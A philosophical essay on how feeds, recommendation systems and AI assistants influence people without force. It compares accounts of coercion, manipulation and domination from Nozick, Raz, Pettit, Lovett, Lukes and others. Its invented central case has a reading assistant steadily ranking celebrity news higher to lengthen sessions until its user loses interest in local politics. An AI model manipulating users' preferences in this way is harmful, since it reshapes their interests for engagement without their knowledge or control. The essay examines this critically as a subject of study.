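# Gradual and Coercive Influence: When Technologies Shape People Without Force, and When That Is Domination

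## Coercion, persuasion, manipulation and domination

Feeds, recommendation systems and AI assistants all choose what a person sees next. A feed orders posts. A recommendation system predicts which video or product someone is likely to pick and puts it near the top. An AI assistant answers questions and may also select what its user reads or buys. All of them influence people without force or threats. Influence here means any change that one party or system causes in what another believes, wants or does. Philosophers and political theorists disagree about whether such influence wrongs anyone, and much of the disagreement depends on a few distinctions that are older than the technology.

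For a long time, political philosophers worried mainly about force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Aquinas, Hobbes, Locke and Kant broadly agreed that coercion is a power held by states and other violent agents, and that the important question is who may use it. John Stuart Mill widened the concern in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion" and thought custom could hold back whole civilisations for centuries.

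The economist John Kenneth Galbraith later distinguished three kinds of power by their instruments in *The Anatomy of Power* (1983). Condign power works through punishment, compensatory power through reward, and conditioned power by shaping what people believe. Athenarium's *The rule of three*, a blog summary of the book, gives advertising as the most familiar example of open conditioning, and schooling and patriotic ceremony as subtler ones. Galbraith also saw a long historical shift from punishment towards conditioning. His argument prompted Nederveen Pieterse (2005) to ask in *Metamorphoses of Power* whether power really does shift over time from coercion to persuasion and cooperation.

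Most of the influence feeds and assistants have on people's beliefs and tastes would count as conditioning. But that category is so broad that it covers both good teaching and propaganda, and telling them apart requires narrower concepts.

### Coercion and the baseline

Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Force acts on the body, as when a guard locks a cell. A threat works through the victim's choice, because a robber who demands money at gunpoint needs his victim to decide to hand it over. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, observes that the great majority of recent accounts concentrate on threats, following a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick.

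Nozick's conditions for coercion are roughly as follows. The coercer wants to keep someone from doing a certain act, and tells her that if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to her than not doing it. She finds this credible and refrains, partly to make the consequence less likely. On this account, a threat that fails is only attempted coercion, though some later writers disagree.

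The difficulty is in defining a threat, because an ordinary offer has the same logical form. A robber and a shopkeeper can both say "I will do this if and only if you do that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion points out that a back-alley robber and a pharmaceutical company could both say "your money or your life", and the company might be making a life-saving offer.

A threat, unlike an offer, proposes to make someone worse off if she refuses than she would be at some starting point, which philosophers call the baseline. A robber makes a threat because someone who refuses him gets hurt, and people who keep their wallets do not normally get hurt. A travel agent makes an offer because someone who turns it down goes without the holiday, which is how things stood before the agent spoke.

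That works as long as everyone agrees on what is normal, but "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats an enslaved man every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the man does. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the man performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the man would be better off than he could expect, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the enslaved man would prefer the moral one.

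Critics have attacked both Nozick's account of the baselines and the weight he gave to preference. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book became the standard later treatment, ties coercion more closely to morality than Nozick did. On his view, a proposal is coercive only if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Others want a definition free of moral judgement. They argue that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone legitimately, and that a definition which makes all coercion illegitimate would exclude this case.

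Philosophers also dispute whether offers can coerce. Joel Feinberg thought they could. In an example of his that Kiener cites, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's impoverished mother has sex with him. The millionaire did not cause her situation and proposes to improve it, yet Feinberg held that he leaves her no real choice.

These puzzles also arise with technology. Suppose a free photo service tells its users that it will delete their archives unless they accept tracking. Compared with last week, when storage came without this condition, that is a threat. If the company never owed anyone free storage, it looks more like the company is ending a gift and offering to continue storage in exchange for tracking. In the slave case, the owner's habit of beating the slave set the expected course of events, so anyone who judges his proposal against expectations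 is using a baseline that he created. Similarly, a party that can gradually shift what counts as normal can make its later demands look generous.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and letting her weigh them. The persuader relies on the reasons being good, or at least on the listener finding them good when she thinks about them, and the listener can reply. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, lists rational persuasion with coercion and manipulation among the ways of influencing behaviour, and notes that manipulation seems morally troubling in ways that rational persuasion does not.

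Manipulation is influence that works by spoiling, sidestepping or disregarding the target's reasoning, and is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, though accounts differ on the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts from ordinary cases. Irving wants Tonya to choose one thing, but she plans to choose another and his arguments haven't changed her mind. He might exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty about hers, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice.

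The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished manipulation from coercion in a way that most later writers find useful. Coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves them alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." A robber's victim can reason perfectly well, but the robber has taken away her option of keeping both her money and her life. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leaves Othello's options unchanged but works on what he believes, suspects and feels until he chooses disastrously.

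People usually know when someone is coercing them, and resent it. But when someone manipulates a person's preferences, she may go along willingly and defend the result as her own. Complaints are therefore an unreliable way to detect manipulation, though a lack of complaints is not evidence of it either.

Raz's distinction works for the central cases but is less clear in others. If Irving tells Tonya that he will end the friendship unless she does as he wishes, most people would call it emotional blackmail, a kind of manipulation. Yet Irving has also removed an option, because Tonya can no longer both refuse and keep her friend. The philosopher Joel Rudinow described a man who fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who requests his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him. It seems right to say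 that he manipulated both of them, though he changed only the psychiatrist's situation and not her beliefs.

It would also be a mistake to define manipulation as all influence other than coercion and argument. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may put someone off smoking without telling her anything new. A job candidate may dress up for an interview to make a better impression than one day's clothes can justify. Neither is clearly manipulation. If that definition were right and all manipulation were wrong, argument would be the only decent way to influence another person, which few philosophers accept.

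### Domination

Coercion and manipulation are ways of acting on someone, whereas domination is a relation between two parties that can exist whatever either of them is doing at the moment. To be dominated is to be subject to social power that lacks suitable control or constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces the word to the Latin *dominus*, a master, and takes slavery, tyranny and the power of men over women in patriarchal societies as the standard examples. Domination comes in degrees, so a party can dominate without having total power. Storms and diseases can ruin lives, but they dominate only figuratively, because only people or what they have made can dominate.

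In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae gives the definition that many theorists would start from: A dominates B when A has an arbitrary or unconstrained power to interfere with B. He adds that this leaves open hard questions, such as what makes power arbitrary and what sorts of entity can be A. Theorists disagree about these questions, including whether A can be a company, a set of norms or a piece of software, and about whether A must ever use the power.

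Coercion is an act and domination is a relation, so either can occur without the other. A slave owner might be too lazy or too kind to interfere with the people he owns. He does not threaten or trick them, and they spend the day much as they please. But he could change his mind tomorrow, and they could do nothing to stop him. On the republican view, uncontrolled power dominates even when nobody uses it, so this is domination without coercion. Theorists outside that tradition mostly accept something similar, that domination can persist through periods when the dominator does nothing.

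The political theorist Dorothea Gädeke argues that coercion can occur without domination. In her example, a man who has just escaped from slavery in the antebellum American South robs an elderly slave owner by threatening to beat him. The robber coerces his victim, but the law fully protects the victim and treats the robber as property to be returned to slavery if caught. Gädeke concludes that the robber has only an opportunistic capacity to interfere and does not dominate the slave owner. Her conclusion depends on her view that domination is fundamentally a matter of unequal standing. If any uncontrolled power to interfere is enough for domination, then the robber does dominate his victim for a few minutes.

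Manipulation can also occur without domination. Weaker parties often manipulate because they have no open way to get what they want. A teenager who nags and sulks until her parents buy a phone may be manipulating them, but the parents hold nearly all the power in the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation cites Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who suggests that prisoners' manipulation of staff can be a low-key way of fighting back.

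A company that never coerces its users might therefore still manipulate them, and it might dominate them even if it does neither.

### Three senses of "gradual"

Gradual influence consists of steps that are each too small to notice or object to, but that add up to a large effect. These steps can add up in different places, and where they do affects what evidence could reveal them.

Small changes can add up within one person. Suppose that celebrity stories make up 10% of someone's reading list, and that their share rises by half a percentage point a week. Each list looks the same as the one before it, and a complaint about any single week would sound absurd. After two years, the share is 62%. To see the change, someone would have to compare her current list with the first one, which she probably did not keep.

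Small effects can also add up across a population. If a change in ranking leads one in 500 users to skip a local election, five million users would cast 10,000 fewer votes. No user can tell whether the change kept her from voting, and her own loss may be trivial. The drop in turnout can happen overnight, so it is "gradual" only in that each person's part in it is slight. Studying a single user would reveal almost nothing, but comparing a large group that got the new ranking with one that did not might reveal a good deal.

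Shared norms can also shift slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination retells Václav Havel's example of a grocer in Communist Czechoslovakia who puts the regime's slogans in his shop window. The sign both shows his cooperation and extends the regime's reach. The political theorist Sharon Krause gives the example of her mother, who insisted that Krause take smaller, more "ladylike" steps than came naturally. Her mother was enforcing a standard that she had not invented and that governed her too. Such change is the hardest to measure because the people a researcher would use for comparison have absorbed the same norms.

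One system can have all of these effects at once. An assistant that nudges each user a little every week may change individual tastes and some public outcomes and, over the years, alter what everyone considers normal to care about.

### The reading assistant

An invented case makes the rival views easier to compare. A woman who follows local politics closely starts using an AI assistant to choose her evening reading. The assistant never blocks an article, threatens her or tells her anything false, but each week it ranks celebrity news slightly higher because celebrity news lengthens her sessions. After two years she has lost her interest in local politics, and she says she is content. The company that runs the assistant could instead have steered her towards gardening or one party's account of the school budget.

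Coercion is the easiest charge to dismiss. The assistant uses no force and makes no proposal to her, so there is no threat to measure against a baseline. It has not taken away an option in any obvious sense, because she can still ask for the council minutes and get them. It has not rationally persuaded her either, because it never gave her a reason to think that celebrities deserve more of her evening than the school budget.

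Whether the ranking was manipulative is harder to settle. It acted on her preferences and left her options nearly untouched, which puts it on the manipulation side of Raz's contrast, but it is less clear whether it perverted her decision-making. A defender of the company could say that no neutral order was available, since something has to come first on any list, just as a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. But the lack of a neutral order would not show that this one wasn't manipulative. The entry on manipulation gives the example of a man on a packed subway train who cannot avoid bumping into people but uses this to shove a rival for a job out of the door, which he could have avoided.

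But the man on the train meant to do it, whereas perhaps nobody at the company wanted the woman to stop reading about politics, or even knew that she had. The software may just have kept whatever lengthened her sessions. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires an intention.

Whether the company dominates her may depend less on the ranking it chose than on its ability to choose a different one. Much then depends on whether she or anyone else can limit that ability, and on what she would lose by leaving the service.

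Her contentment is some evidence against each of these charges, since people do lose old interests and are often right not to miss them. But we would also expect her to be content if the assistant had reshaped her tastes. Did anyone or anything wrong her, and if so, who or what?

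## The republican view that uncontrolled power dominates even when it is not used

A republican would first ask what the company could do to its reader if it chose, and only then what its ranking did. Republicans in this sense belong to a school of political philosophy, unrelated to the American party, that scholars revived in the late twentieth century. Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett are its best-known theorists of domination. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the school takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome. A Roman slave depended on his master's will, however much the master let him do, while a free person could choose as she wished across a standard range of matters, whatever other people wanted her to do.

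### The kindly slaveholder

Republicans argue against the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin with the case of a slaveholder who is too kind to interfere with the people he owns. Berlin held that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with them, and by that standard these enslaved people seem almost entirely free. Republicans reply that they can do as they like only because the slaveholder permits it.

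Pettit builds his general account of domination from single choices. A choice is a set of options that are up to the person, such as speaking for the government, speaking against it or keeping quiet. Another party dominates her in that choice if it has the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will. In Pettit's example, an employer can fire workers who speak out politically, but at election time he lets them say what they like. He still dominates them in this choice because their freedom to speak ultimately depends on his will.

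Lovett and Pettit both require freedom to be robust, meaning it must hold even if the powerful change their minds, but they do not require this for every choice. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices that people need to flourish in their society. His examples include communicating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. The list can change with technology and culture, and the law has to define each liberty so that everyone can have it at the same time.

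Under his "eyeball test", people are sufficiently protected when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be afraid or deferential because of the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have good reason for fear, so a slave fails it even if he is too brave to fear a master who can have him whipped, and a timid person can pass it while fearing someone who cannot interfere with her. Protection can be sufficient even if interference remains possible, since the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

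The test fits awkwardly with software, because a reader may not know that a company has any power over her. Pettit allows for this, holding that someone who learns only afterwards that another party had such power was unfree all along. The dominating party, however, must know what it can do. If nobody at the company realised that it could redirect its readers' interests, on Pettit's account it would have the means to do so but not yet the power.

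### When every option stays open

For Pettit, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it or misrepresenting it, or by credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Crushing the bicycle removes the option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. Telling a credulous owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option without damaging the bicycle.

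The hard case is when every option stays open and only the person's preference changes. The reading assistant deleted nothing, so it did not remove an option. Whether it replaced one depends on how finely we divide options. Reading the council minutes from the top of a list and reading them after a search could be one option or two. Pettit would count them as two only if the difference matters to the person or is treated by convention as mattering. The extra search probably mattered a little to the woman at the start of the two years, but it no longer did by the end, because she had stopped wanting the minutes. If her own concerns were the only test, a slow change in them could hide the loss of an option. The appeal to convention prevents this unless the conventions change too.

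The assistant can more plausibly be accused of misrepresentation. If it labels its list "Most important for you tonight" but orders it by expected session length, it misleads her about the articles. If it honestly labels the list "Stories likely to keep you reading", it is hard to say what it has misrepresented, though the list might change her tastes just as much. So a change in her preferences counts as interference in Pettit's sense only when someone causes it by tampering with her options or her understanding of them.

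Capasso argues in *Manipulation as digital invasion* that misrepresentation includes misleading people with true statements, by leaving out information or supplying too much. The target cannot tell how or why the manipulator has changed their view of the situation. Pettit calls this "forming your will in the dark". When the target also has no control over what is happening, Capasso calls the manipulation an invasion, which is a form of domination.

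Capasso applies this to digital nudges, which are design features that steer people without forbidding anything. A nudge is invasive if it fails to follow the user's interests, distorts options the user values, exposes the user to misrepresentation they do not control, or leaves them no way to check and counter it. The reading assistant seems to meet at least the last condition. Whether it fails to follow its user's interests depends on whether we mean the interests she had two years ago or the ones she has now, and Capasso's test does not specify which.

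In Capasso's view, a firm that announces its nudges and means well may still dominate its users, because it still has the power to manipulate them. But she does not think that every nudge dominates. Pettit himself saw no manipulation in a rule that treats people as organ donors unless they opt out, because he thought it did not distort the options people value.

### Adapting and ingratiating

The company's most natural defence is that its reader is content. Pettit's argument against such defences, in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), starts from a disagreement between Hobbes and Berlin. Suppose a person has a choice between two doors, and A is open but B is locked. For Hobbes, she is free if she wants A and unfree if she wants B. She could therefore become free by talking herself into wanting A, even though B stays locked. *Freedom*, an article from the Institute for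 Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of a prisoner who adapts his preferences to his warden's. It would be absurd to say that he had freed himself. Berlin concluded that a person is free only if every door is open, including the ones she does not want to use.

Pettit uses the same kind of argument against Berlin. Both doors are now open, but a doorkeeper can shut B whenever he likes and is inclined to do so. The woman flatters him until he likes her and leaves it open. If freedom were only the absence of interference, she would have made herself free by flattering him, which Pettit finds just as absurd. He concludes that she is free only if the doors are open and nobody has the power to shut them.

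The flattery argument is easier to resist than the adaptation argument because the flatterer really can walk through door B, while the prisoner's door stays locked. A follower of Berlin could also say that the flatterer has lost an option by Berlin's standard, since she cannot use door B without flattering the doorkeeper. Pettit therefore needs a case where the doorkeeper is kind without being flattered, as the slaveholder was. The two sides then simply disagree about whether living under an unused power is a loss of freedom.

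The adaptation argument is also weaker against the reading assistant than it might seem. It shows that people do not regain a blocked option by becoming content without it, but not that someone loses freedom when her tastes change and her options stay open. If the company had blocked news about local politics and the woman had then stopped caring, the argument would count directly against the company. Here it shows only that the company cannot cite her contentment as proof that she is free.

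### Rules, control and the way out

Republicans hold that power to interfere dominates only when it lacks suitable control. They do not want to abolish the tax office, for example, even though it interferes with people every year. Lovett and Pettit have disagreed about what counts as suitable control.

In his earlier work, Lovett held that power does not dominate if effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of a society in which one group holds nearly all the power. The other groups cannot challenge it, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The ruling group agrees because the rules will still favour it. Lovett thought this would reduce domination. He even accepted that apartheid might stop being domination, though it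 would still be oppressive, if its officials strictly followed explicit rules.

Pettit wants the people subject to a power to control it. In his main model, the democratic state, a constitution prevents the state from fencing its citizens in or singling some of them out. Citizens choose who governs and can contest decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. This arrangement protects each citizen if those who lose a decision, such as one about putting a prison near their homes, have good reason to blame bad luck rather than a hostile will.

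Suppose the company behind the reading assistant publishes the rule "we rank by expected session length", and an outside auditor can fine it for breaking that rule. This would probably meet Lovett's earlier standard, because the company could no longer rank as it pleased, but it would not meet Pettit's, because the readers had no say in the rule and cannot change it. The woman would keep drifting away from local politics just as before.

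Pettit's standard is also hard to apply because no single citizen controls a state of millions, and no single reader would control a service of that size. If a fair share of control is enough, we have to judge what is fair, and Pettit has tried to keep moral judgements out of the definition of domination. Lovett has since moved to a looser view, that any kind of public constraint on a party's ability to frustrate other people's choices might help.

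According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett denied in 2010 that self-regulation can even reduce domination. Pettit accepts an internal obstacle as a check on power only if it disables someone in the way a deep-seated neurosis might. Both object to dependence on the will of the powerful, and a self-imposed limit lasts only as long as that will does. If the company promised to reserve a fifth of every list for civic news, its readers might well benefit, but they would depend on its will as much as before if it could drop the promise next quarter without asking anyone.

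Some critics find this view too severe. The political scientist Ian Shapiro describes a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to beat up only black children. If only capacity counts, he dominates the white children equally, which sounds wrong. A republican can reply that he does dominate them all, and that the black children have a further complaint because they are far more likely to get hurt. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that domination is only part of what makes power bad.

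A person's ability to leave also limits the power that others have over her. Lovett's 2010 account made exit costs, meaning what she would lose by leaving, a condition of domination. A worker who can easily get an equally good job hardly depends on her boss. The woman with the assistant might lose her saved articles and have to wait weeks for a new service to learn her habits. If a rival service could import her articles and a record of her habits in ten minutes, she would depend little on the company in Lovett's sense.

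But the difficulty of leaving usually matters because it stops people who want to leave. This reader does not want to leave, and two years of rankings may be part of the reason. Being able to leave easily protects people who notice that something is wrong, so it offers much less protection against changes too gradual to notice.

### Feeds and AI systems

Aytac (2022), in *Digital Domination*, argues that social media companies dominate people in their role as citizens. Pettit separates private domination, for example by a husband or an employer, from public domination by the state. Aytac proposes classifying domination by the choices at stake instead of by who holds the power, and calls the companies' power "quasi-public" because private firms use it to regulate political speech. In content moderation, for example, the company decides the meaning of contestable terms such as "hate speech".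 On this view, the company dominates its users even if it decides well, because they still depend on its discretion.

Aytac's argument about ranking bears more closely on the reading assistant. People can argue about politics by deliberating with opponents, confronting them, or both. Algorithms that reward outrage make deliberation slower and more tiring, though still possible. An algorithm that made it very hard to band together with like-minded people would also narrow the choice, since some causes call for confrontation. The complaint would therefore apply even to a ranking that most of us approved of. Aytac accepts that the evidence on echo chambers is mixed and that, on a sceptical reading, the claim about ranking would apply only to some users.

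Aytac argues that a social media company may dominate its users even though it gave them more ways to speak, just as a lender may dominate a borrower after the loan has widened her options. Leaving a platform is hard because its value depends largely on how many people use it, so a user who moves to a smaller one loses most of her audience. Facebook set up an oversight board that can reverse its content decisions, but Aytac does not count this as control by users while the arrangement depends on executives' goodwill.

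Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, a separate paper with the same main title, relies more heavily on the claim that power can dominate even when it is not used. He grants that recent research has eased some fears about feeds radicalising people, but argues that feeds still compromise freedom because companies could use them to shape people's ideas without being held accountable. This moves too quickly. If a feed cannot change anyone's views, the company has no power to change them, used or unused. Weak effects so far don't rule out a larger capacity, but someone still has to show that it exists.

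In Hamilton's smallest example, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted advertisements on other devices will not spoil the surprise. Nobody has stopped him from doing anything, but he has adjusted his behaviour to a power he does not control, and Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. The example shows how people change what they do because of what someone else might do. But keeping a ring secret is hardly a basic liberty, and the man protected himself with a couple of clicks, so Pettit's restrictions on what counts as domination would probably exclude the case.

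Hamilton is more convincing on why quitting may not help. People who wanted to avoid Google's data collection would have to give up most of the internet, even for work. Those who leave a platform still live under politicians and laws that its remaining users helped choose. He considers controls such as a "Not Interested" button a real but limited gain in users' power.

*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2025) extends the argument from platforms to AI systems that seem more harmless. Maas argues that the basic liberties people need to function as equals in society increasingly depend on AI systems that nobody can hold to account, because regulation is ineffective. Since these liberties belong to every citizen, Maas concludes that all citizens of digital societies live under domination.

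Maas describes this as a relation between the AI and the person subject to it, whereas Pettit and Lovett require a dominator with a will. Hamilton cites the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no wills. They think automated decisions might even reduce domination by leaving officials less discretion, provided citizens can contest the results. On that view, the potential dominators are the people who build and deploy the systems. Maas's argument would still work wherever a firm could change a system at will, but if nobody could, it would need a theory on which systems themselves can dominate.

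### "Cheap domination"

Critics of republicanism worry about conclusions like Maas's, that every citizen of a digital society is dominated. If every unchecked capacity to interfere dominates, then domination is everywhere and hardly seems worth complaining about, a problem known as "cheap domination". Marilyn Friedman gives the example of a gifted persuader who could talk gullible people out of their savings but never does. It seems odd to say that he dominates them, and even more odd to ask the state to make him less persuasive.

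Friedman's remedy is to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. But then a woman who escapes her husband's interference by placating him would not be dominated, and cases like hers are a large part of why the republican theory appeals to many feminists. Another remedy is to count only what someone can do without risking punishment. The persuader would risk prosecution if he defrauded people of their savings, so he may not have that power in the relevant sense. But he would not risk prosecution for talking a person out of her interest in local politics, so this remedy does not cover that case.

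Groups make the problem harder. Keith Dowding observed that, whatever a person wants to do, some coalition of others could stop her. Pettit replies that we should distinguish what an existing agent can do from what would become possible if a new agent came into being. A person under an existing agent's power has reason to complain even if the agent is unlikely to use it, but a merely possible agent should worry her only to the extent that it is likely to appear.

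Lovett calls the important borderline case a "latent team", a group whose members have solved, or are about to solve, the problem of acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a professor in front of her students with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The students could drive the professor out, but none of them has reason to expect the others to join in. The diners and staff can count on one another to act, and the man knows it. This reply does not help a technology company, because the company is already organised to act and has managers who can order a change.

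On McCammon's narrower account, domination requires "impositional" power, which lets one party be confident of replacing another's will with its own, typically by making refusal worse for the other party than compliance. This excludes the persuader, whose listeners can say no. Unfortunately, it also excludes nearly everything else that works without force or threats, including the reading assistant. One could argue that a system able to instil any taste in a person would replace that person's will more thoroughly than a threat does, but McCammon's central cases involve making refusal worse.

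Dorothea Gädeke, who gave the earlier example of the escaped slave who robs a slave owner, appeals instead to status. She holds that a capacity to interfere dominates only where norms and laws deny some people equal standing. The persuader and his listeners may have equal standing, in which case he does not dominate them. Her reply avoids counting many trivial cases as domination, but it makes the assistant harder to judge, because it is unclear whether a user who has no say over her feed has a lower social standing or is simply a customer. Gädeke also holds that the background structures can themselves dominate, which Pettit and Lovett deny.

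Pettit's best reply is probably to admit that small dominations are common and reserve serious objections for domination that affects basic liberties. This would exclude some applications of the theory, such as the ring buyer's case, but leave much of Aytac's argument about political speech intact.

### Kolodny's alternative

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with slavery and caste. In a 2023 book he argues that people have a claim against subordination, which means being set beneath another person. According to Pettit, who opposes Kolodny's view, the book holds that someone can be subordinate because another person has power over her, because she has less power than others, or because she gets less regard than others for no good reason. The people involved must also respond to the inequality. For example, the stronger party might use or welcome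 the power, or the weaker one might respond with fear or gratitude. The inequality is less objectionable when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

The difference matters for companies because Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can stand above or below one another in this way. A company therefore could not subordinate its users, though its executives might. But they are unlikely to subordinate the woman with the assistant, because she neither fears them nor feels grateful to them, and may never have thought about them.

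Pettit mainly objects that goodwill could end subordination while leaving the power in place. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife Nora, and he mostly indulges her. Pettit says that if subordination were the problem, Torvald could solve it by being wholly well disposed towards her, perhaps even regretting his power. Nora could also end her subordination by refusing to submit, so she would share the blame if she did not. On the republican view, she needs the law to change, however kind he is. Kolodny also wants the state to protect people in marriage and at work, so the two might support many of the same reforms. But Pettit has the stronger case when the person subject to a power is unlikely to notice it, as with the reading assistant.

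### The republican verdict on the reading assistant

The company knows that it can reorder the woman's list, hide articles or describe them misleadingly, and it needs nobody's agreement to do so. If she would lose a good deal by leaving, Pettit and Lovett would both have grounds to say that the company dominates her, without having to decide whether the ranking manipulated her. How much this matters depends on which choices the company could interfere with. Following and contesting local politics is plausibly a basic liberty, unlike choosing between celebrity news and gardening. The company can dominate her even if nobody meant her harm. Pettit allows that a complaint about domination may properly be directed at a state that failed to check the power, even when there is no wrongdoer to blame.

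The verdict would have been the same on the day she installed the assistant, before it had changed anything about her, or if the company had used its power to make her more interested in local politics. If she and the other readers had real control over the ranking and she had still lost interest in politics, a republican would have little to object to.

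## The structural view that norms and systems dominate by shaping what people want

A structural theorist might object to the reading assistant even if its readers controlled the ranking. Structural theorists ask where a person's wants came from, rather than the republican question of who could interfere with her choices. They think power over wants can affect a person more deeply than any threat.

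Suppose an employer wants his staff to work unpaid weekends and threatens to sack anyone who refuses. The staff still want their weekends and know who is taking them, so they may slow down when he isn't looking, join a union or leave when they can. He also has to keep watching them. Now suppose they come to believe that only slackers take weekends off. He no longer needs to threaten or supervise anyone, and the staff will put pressure on newcomers themselves. They have also lost the wish for something different, which they would need in order to object. The sociologist Steven Lukes, quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013), asked whether controlling people's desires was not "the supreme exercise of power".

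Shaping what people want isn't always worse than threatening them, since a worker who fears for his job suffers in a way that a contented one does not. But if the objection to domination is that it replaces a person's will with someone else's, influence that shapes what that person wants seems to be the more complete form.

### Lukes's three dimensions of power

Lukes developed the idea in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Understanding Society's *Lukes on power* (2010) defines exercising power over another party as affecting it in a way that goes against its interests. Political scientists had disagreed about where to look for such power.

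The first dimension is winning open conflicts. Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, by checking which groups got their way on disputed decisions. Different groups won on different issues, so in 1961 he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method counts only the issues that reach a decision. Powerful parties can also keep issues off the agenda, which is the second dimension. Lukes discusses Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel was the main employer, did not do so until 1962. Crenson argued that the company hardly needed to lobby, because its reputation was enough to discourage people from raising the issue. Pettit can accommodate much of this, since he counts agenda-setting as a way of removing an option.

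In the first two dimensions of power, somebody has a grievance, even if nobody hears it. In the third, power shapes people's wants so that no grievance forms. Lukes later used Martha Nussbaum's work on women in India who depend on men for almost everything, often face violence at home and have no chance to learn the skills that men learn. Some of them regard this as normal and don't feel wronged, so a researcher looking for open or hidden conflict would find none.

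Lukes allows that such power can work without anyone intending it, and even without its holders knowing about it, whereas Pettit requires them to know.

### Constitutive domination

The political theorist Michael Thompson has a similar theory of domination. He distinguishes extractive domination, in which one party takes a benefit from another, from constitutive domination, in which norms, values and habits of thought lead people to accept such arrangements as legitimate. The two support each other, because it is easier to keep extracting a benefit from people who think the arrangement is fair.

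Thompson thinks republicans were wrong to model domination on slavery, where everyone can see the threat of violence. He argues that domination in modern societies often lasts because the people under it do not see it as arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with the example of public goods passing to private elites while many of the people who lose out see this as natural or as free exchange.

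But every society shapes its children's values, and nobody could grow up otherwise. Thompson therefore counts this as domination only when a group at the top of a hierarchy shapes the norms in its own interest, so he has to show that such a group does so. Kogelmann (2025), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, discusses the objection that no theory of this kind has explained how the ruling class's ideas come to prevail. The objection is weaker against a ranking system, because we know how the influence would work. The company chooses a target, the software orders the list accordingly, and the company's records show what people read next. We don't yet know how strong the influence is.

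Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, applies Thompson's idea to platforms such as Google and Facebook. He worries that a few firms at the centre of digital life can determine what everyone else treats as normal there. For example, people get used to clicking "accept" on consent notices to reach the page they want, and come to see the notice as the nuisance. Firms can then use this annoyance to make privacy rules unpopular. Founders of potential rivals adapt too, and come to imagine success as selling their company to a larger one.

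Hoeksema concludes that rights to consent or leave will achieve little by themselves, because people used to the present arrangement will mostly go along with it. He favours strict rules on online manipulation, public access to platforms' research on behaviour, and more digital services under common ownership. He adds to the standard republican account instead of rejecting it, so a firm can dominate people as an agent while the structures around it also dominate them.

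The consent notices are better evidence of habit than of changed wants. Someone could click "accept" for ten years and dislike it every time. The company's records would look the same if she approved, but only then would she have internalised anything in Thompson's sense.

### Forst on power and justification

Rainer Forst, a philosopher in the Frankfurt School tradition of critical theory, describes this kind of power without treating people as passive. In "Noumenal Power" (2015), he defines power as the capacity to move someone to think or do something she otherwise would not have thought or done, and argues that it works through what she takes to be justified. He calls power "noumenal" because it operates through reasons, good or bad.

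For Forst, power works by changing what people accept as a reason to act. Even a robber's threat is power in this sense, because it gives his victim a reason to hand over her purse, whereas snatching it would be force. A teacher's argument and a demagogue's lie are also forms of power, so power is not bad in itself. It becomes domination when people live under an order that lacks a proper justification and have no effective way to demand one, perhaps because one official story has displaced the others.

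The reading assistant fits this account only in part. If the woman took the order of her list as a judgement about which news mattered, the ranking influenced what she thought was worth her time. But if her interest faded only because she saw less news about the council, it is hard to identify any reason she accepted, good or bad.

### Havel's grocer and Winner's machines

Havel's "The Power of the Powerless" (1978) describes a grocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. He has no interest in the message. He displays it because it came from head office with the vegetables, he has always done so, and he could get into trouble if he didn't. A woman who walks past without reading it may have hung a similar slogan in the corridor at her office. Each sign shows other people what the regime expects of them, so everyone who displays one adds to the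 pressure on the rest. Havel thought this made people, up to and including the prime minister, both victims and instruments of the system.

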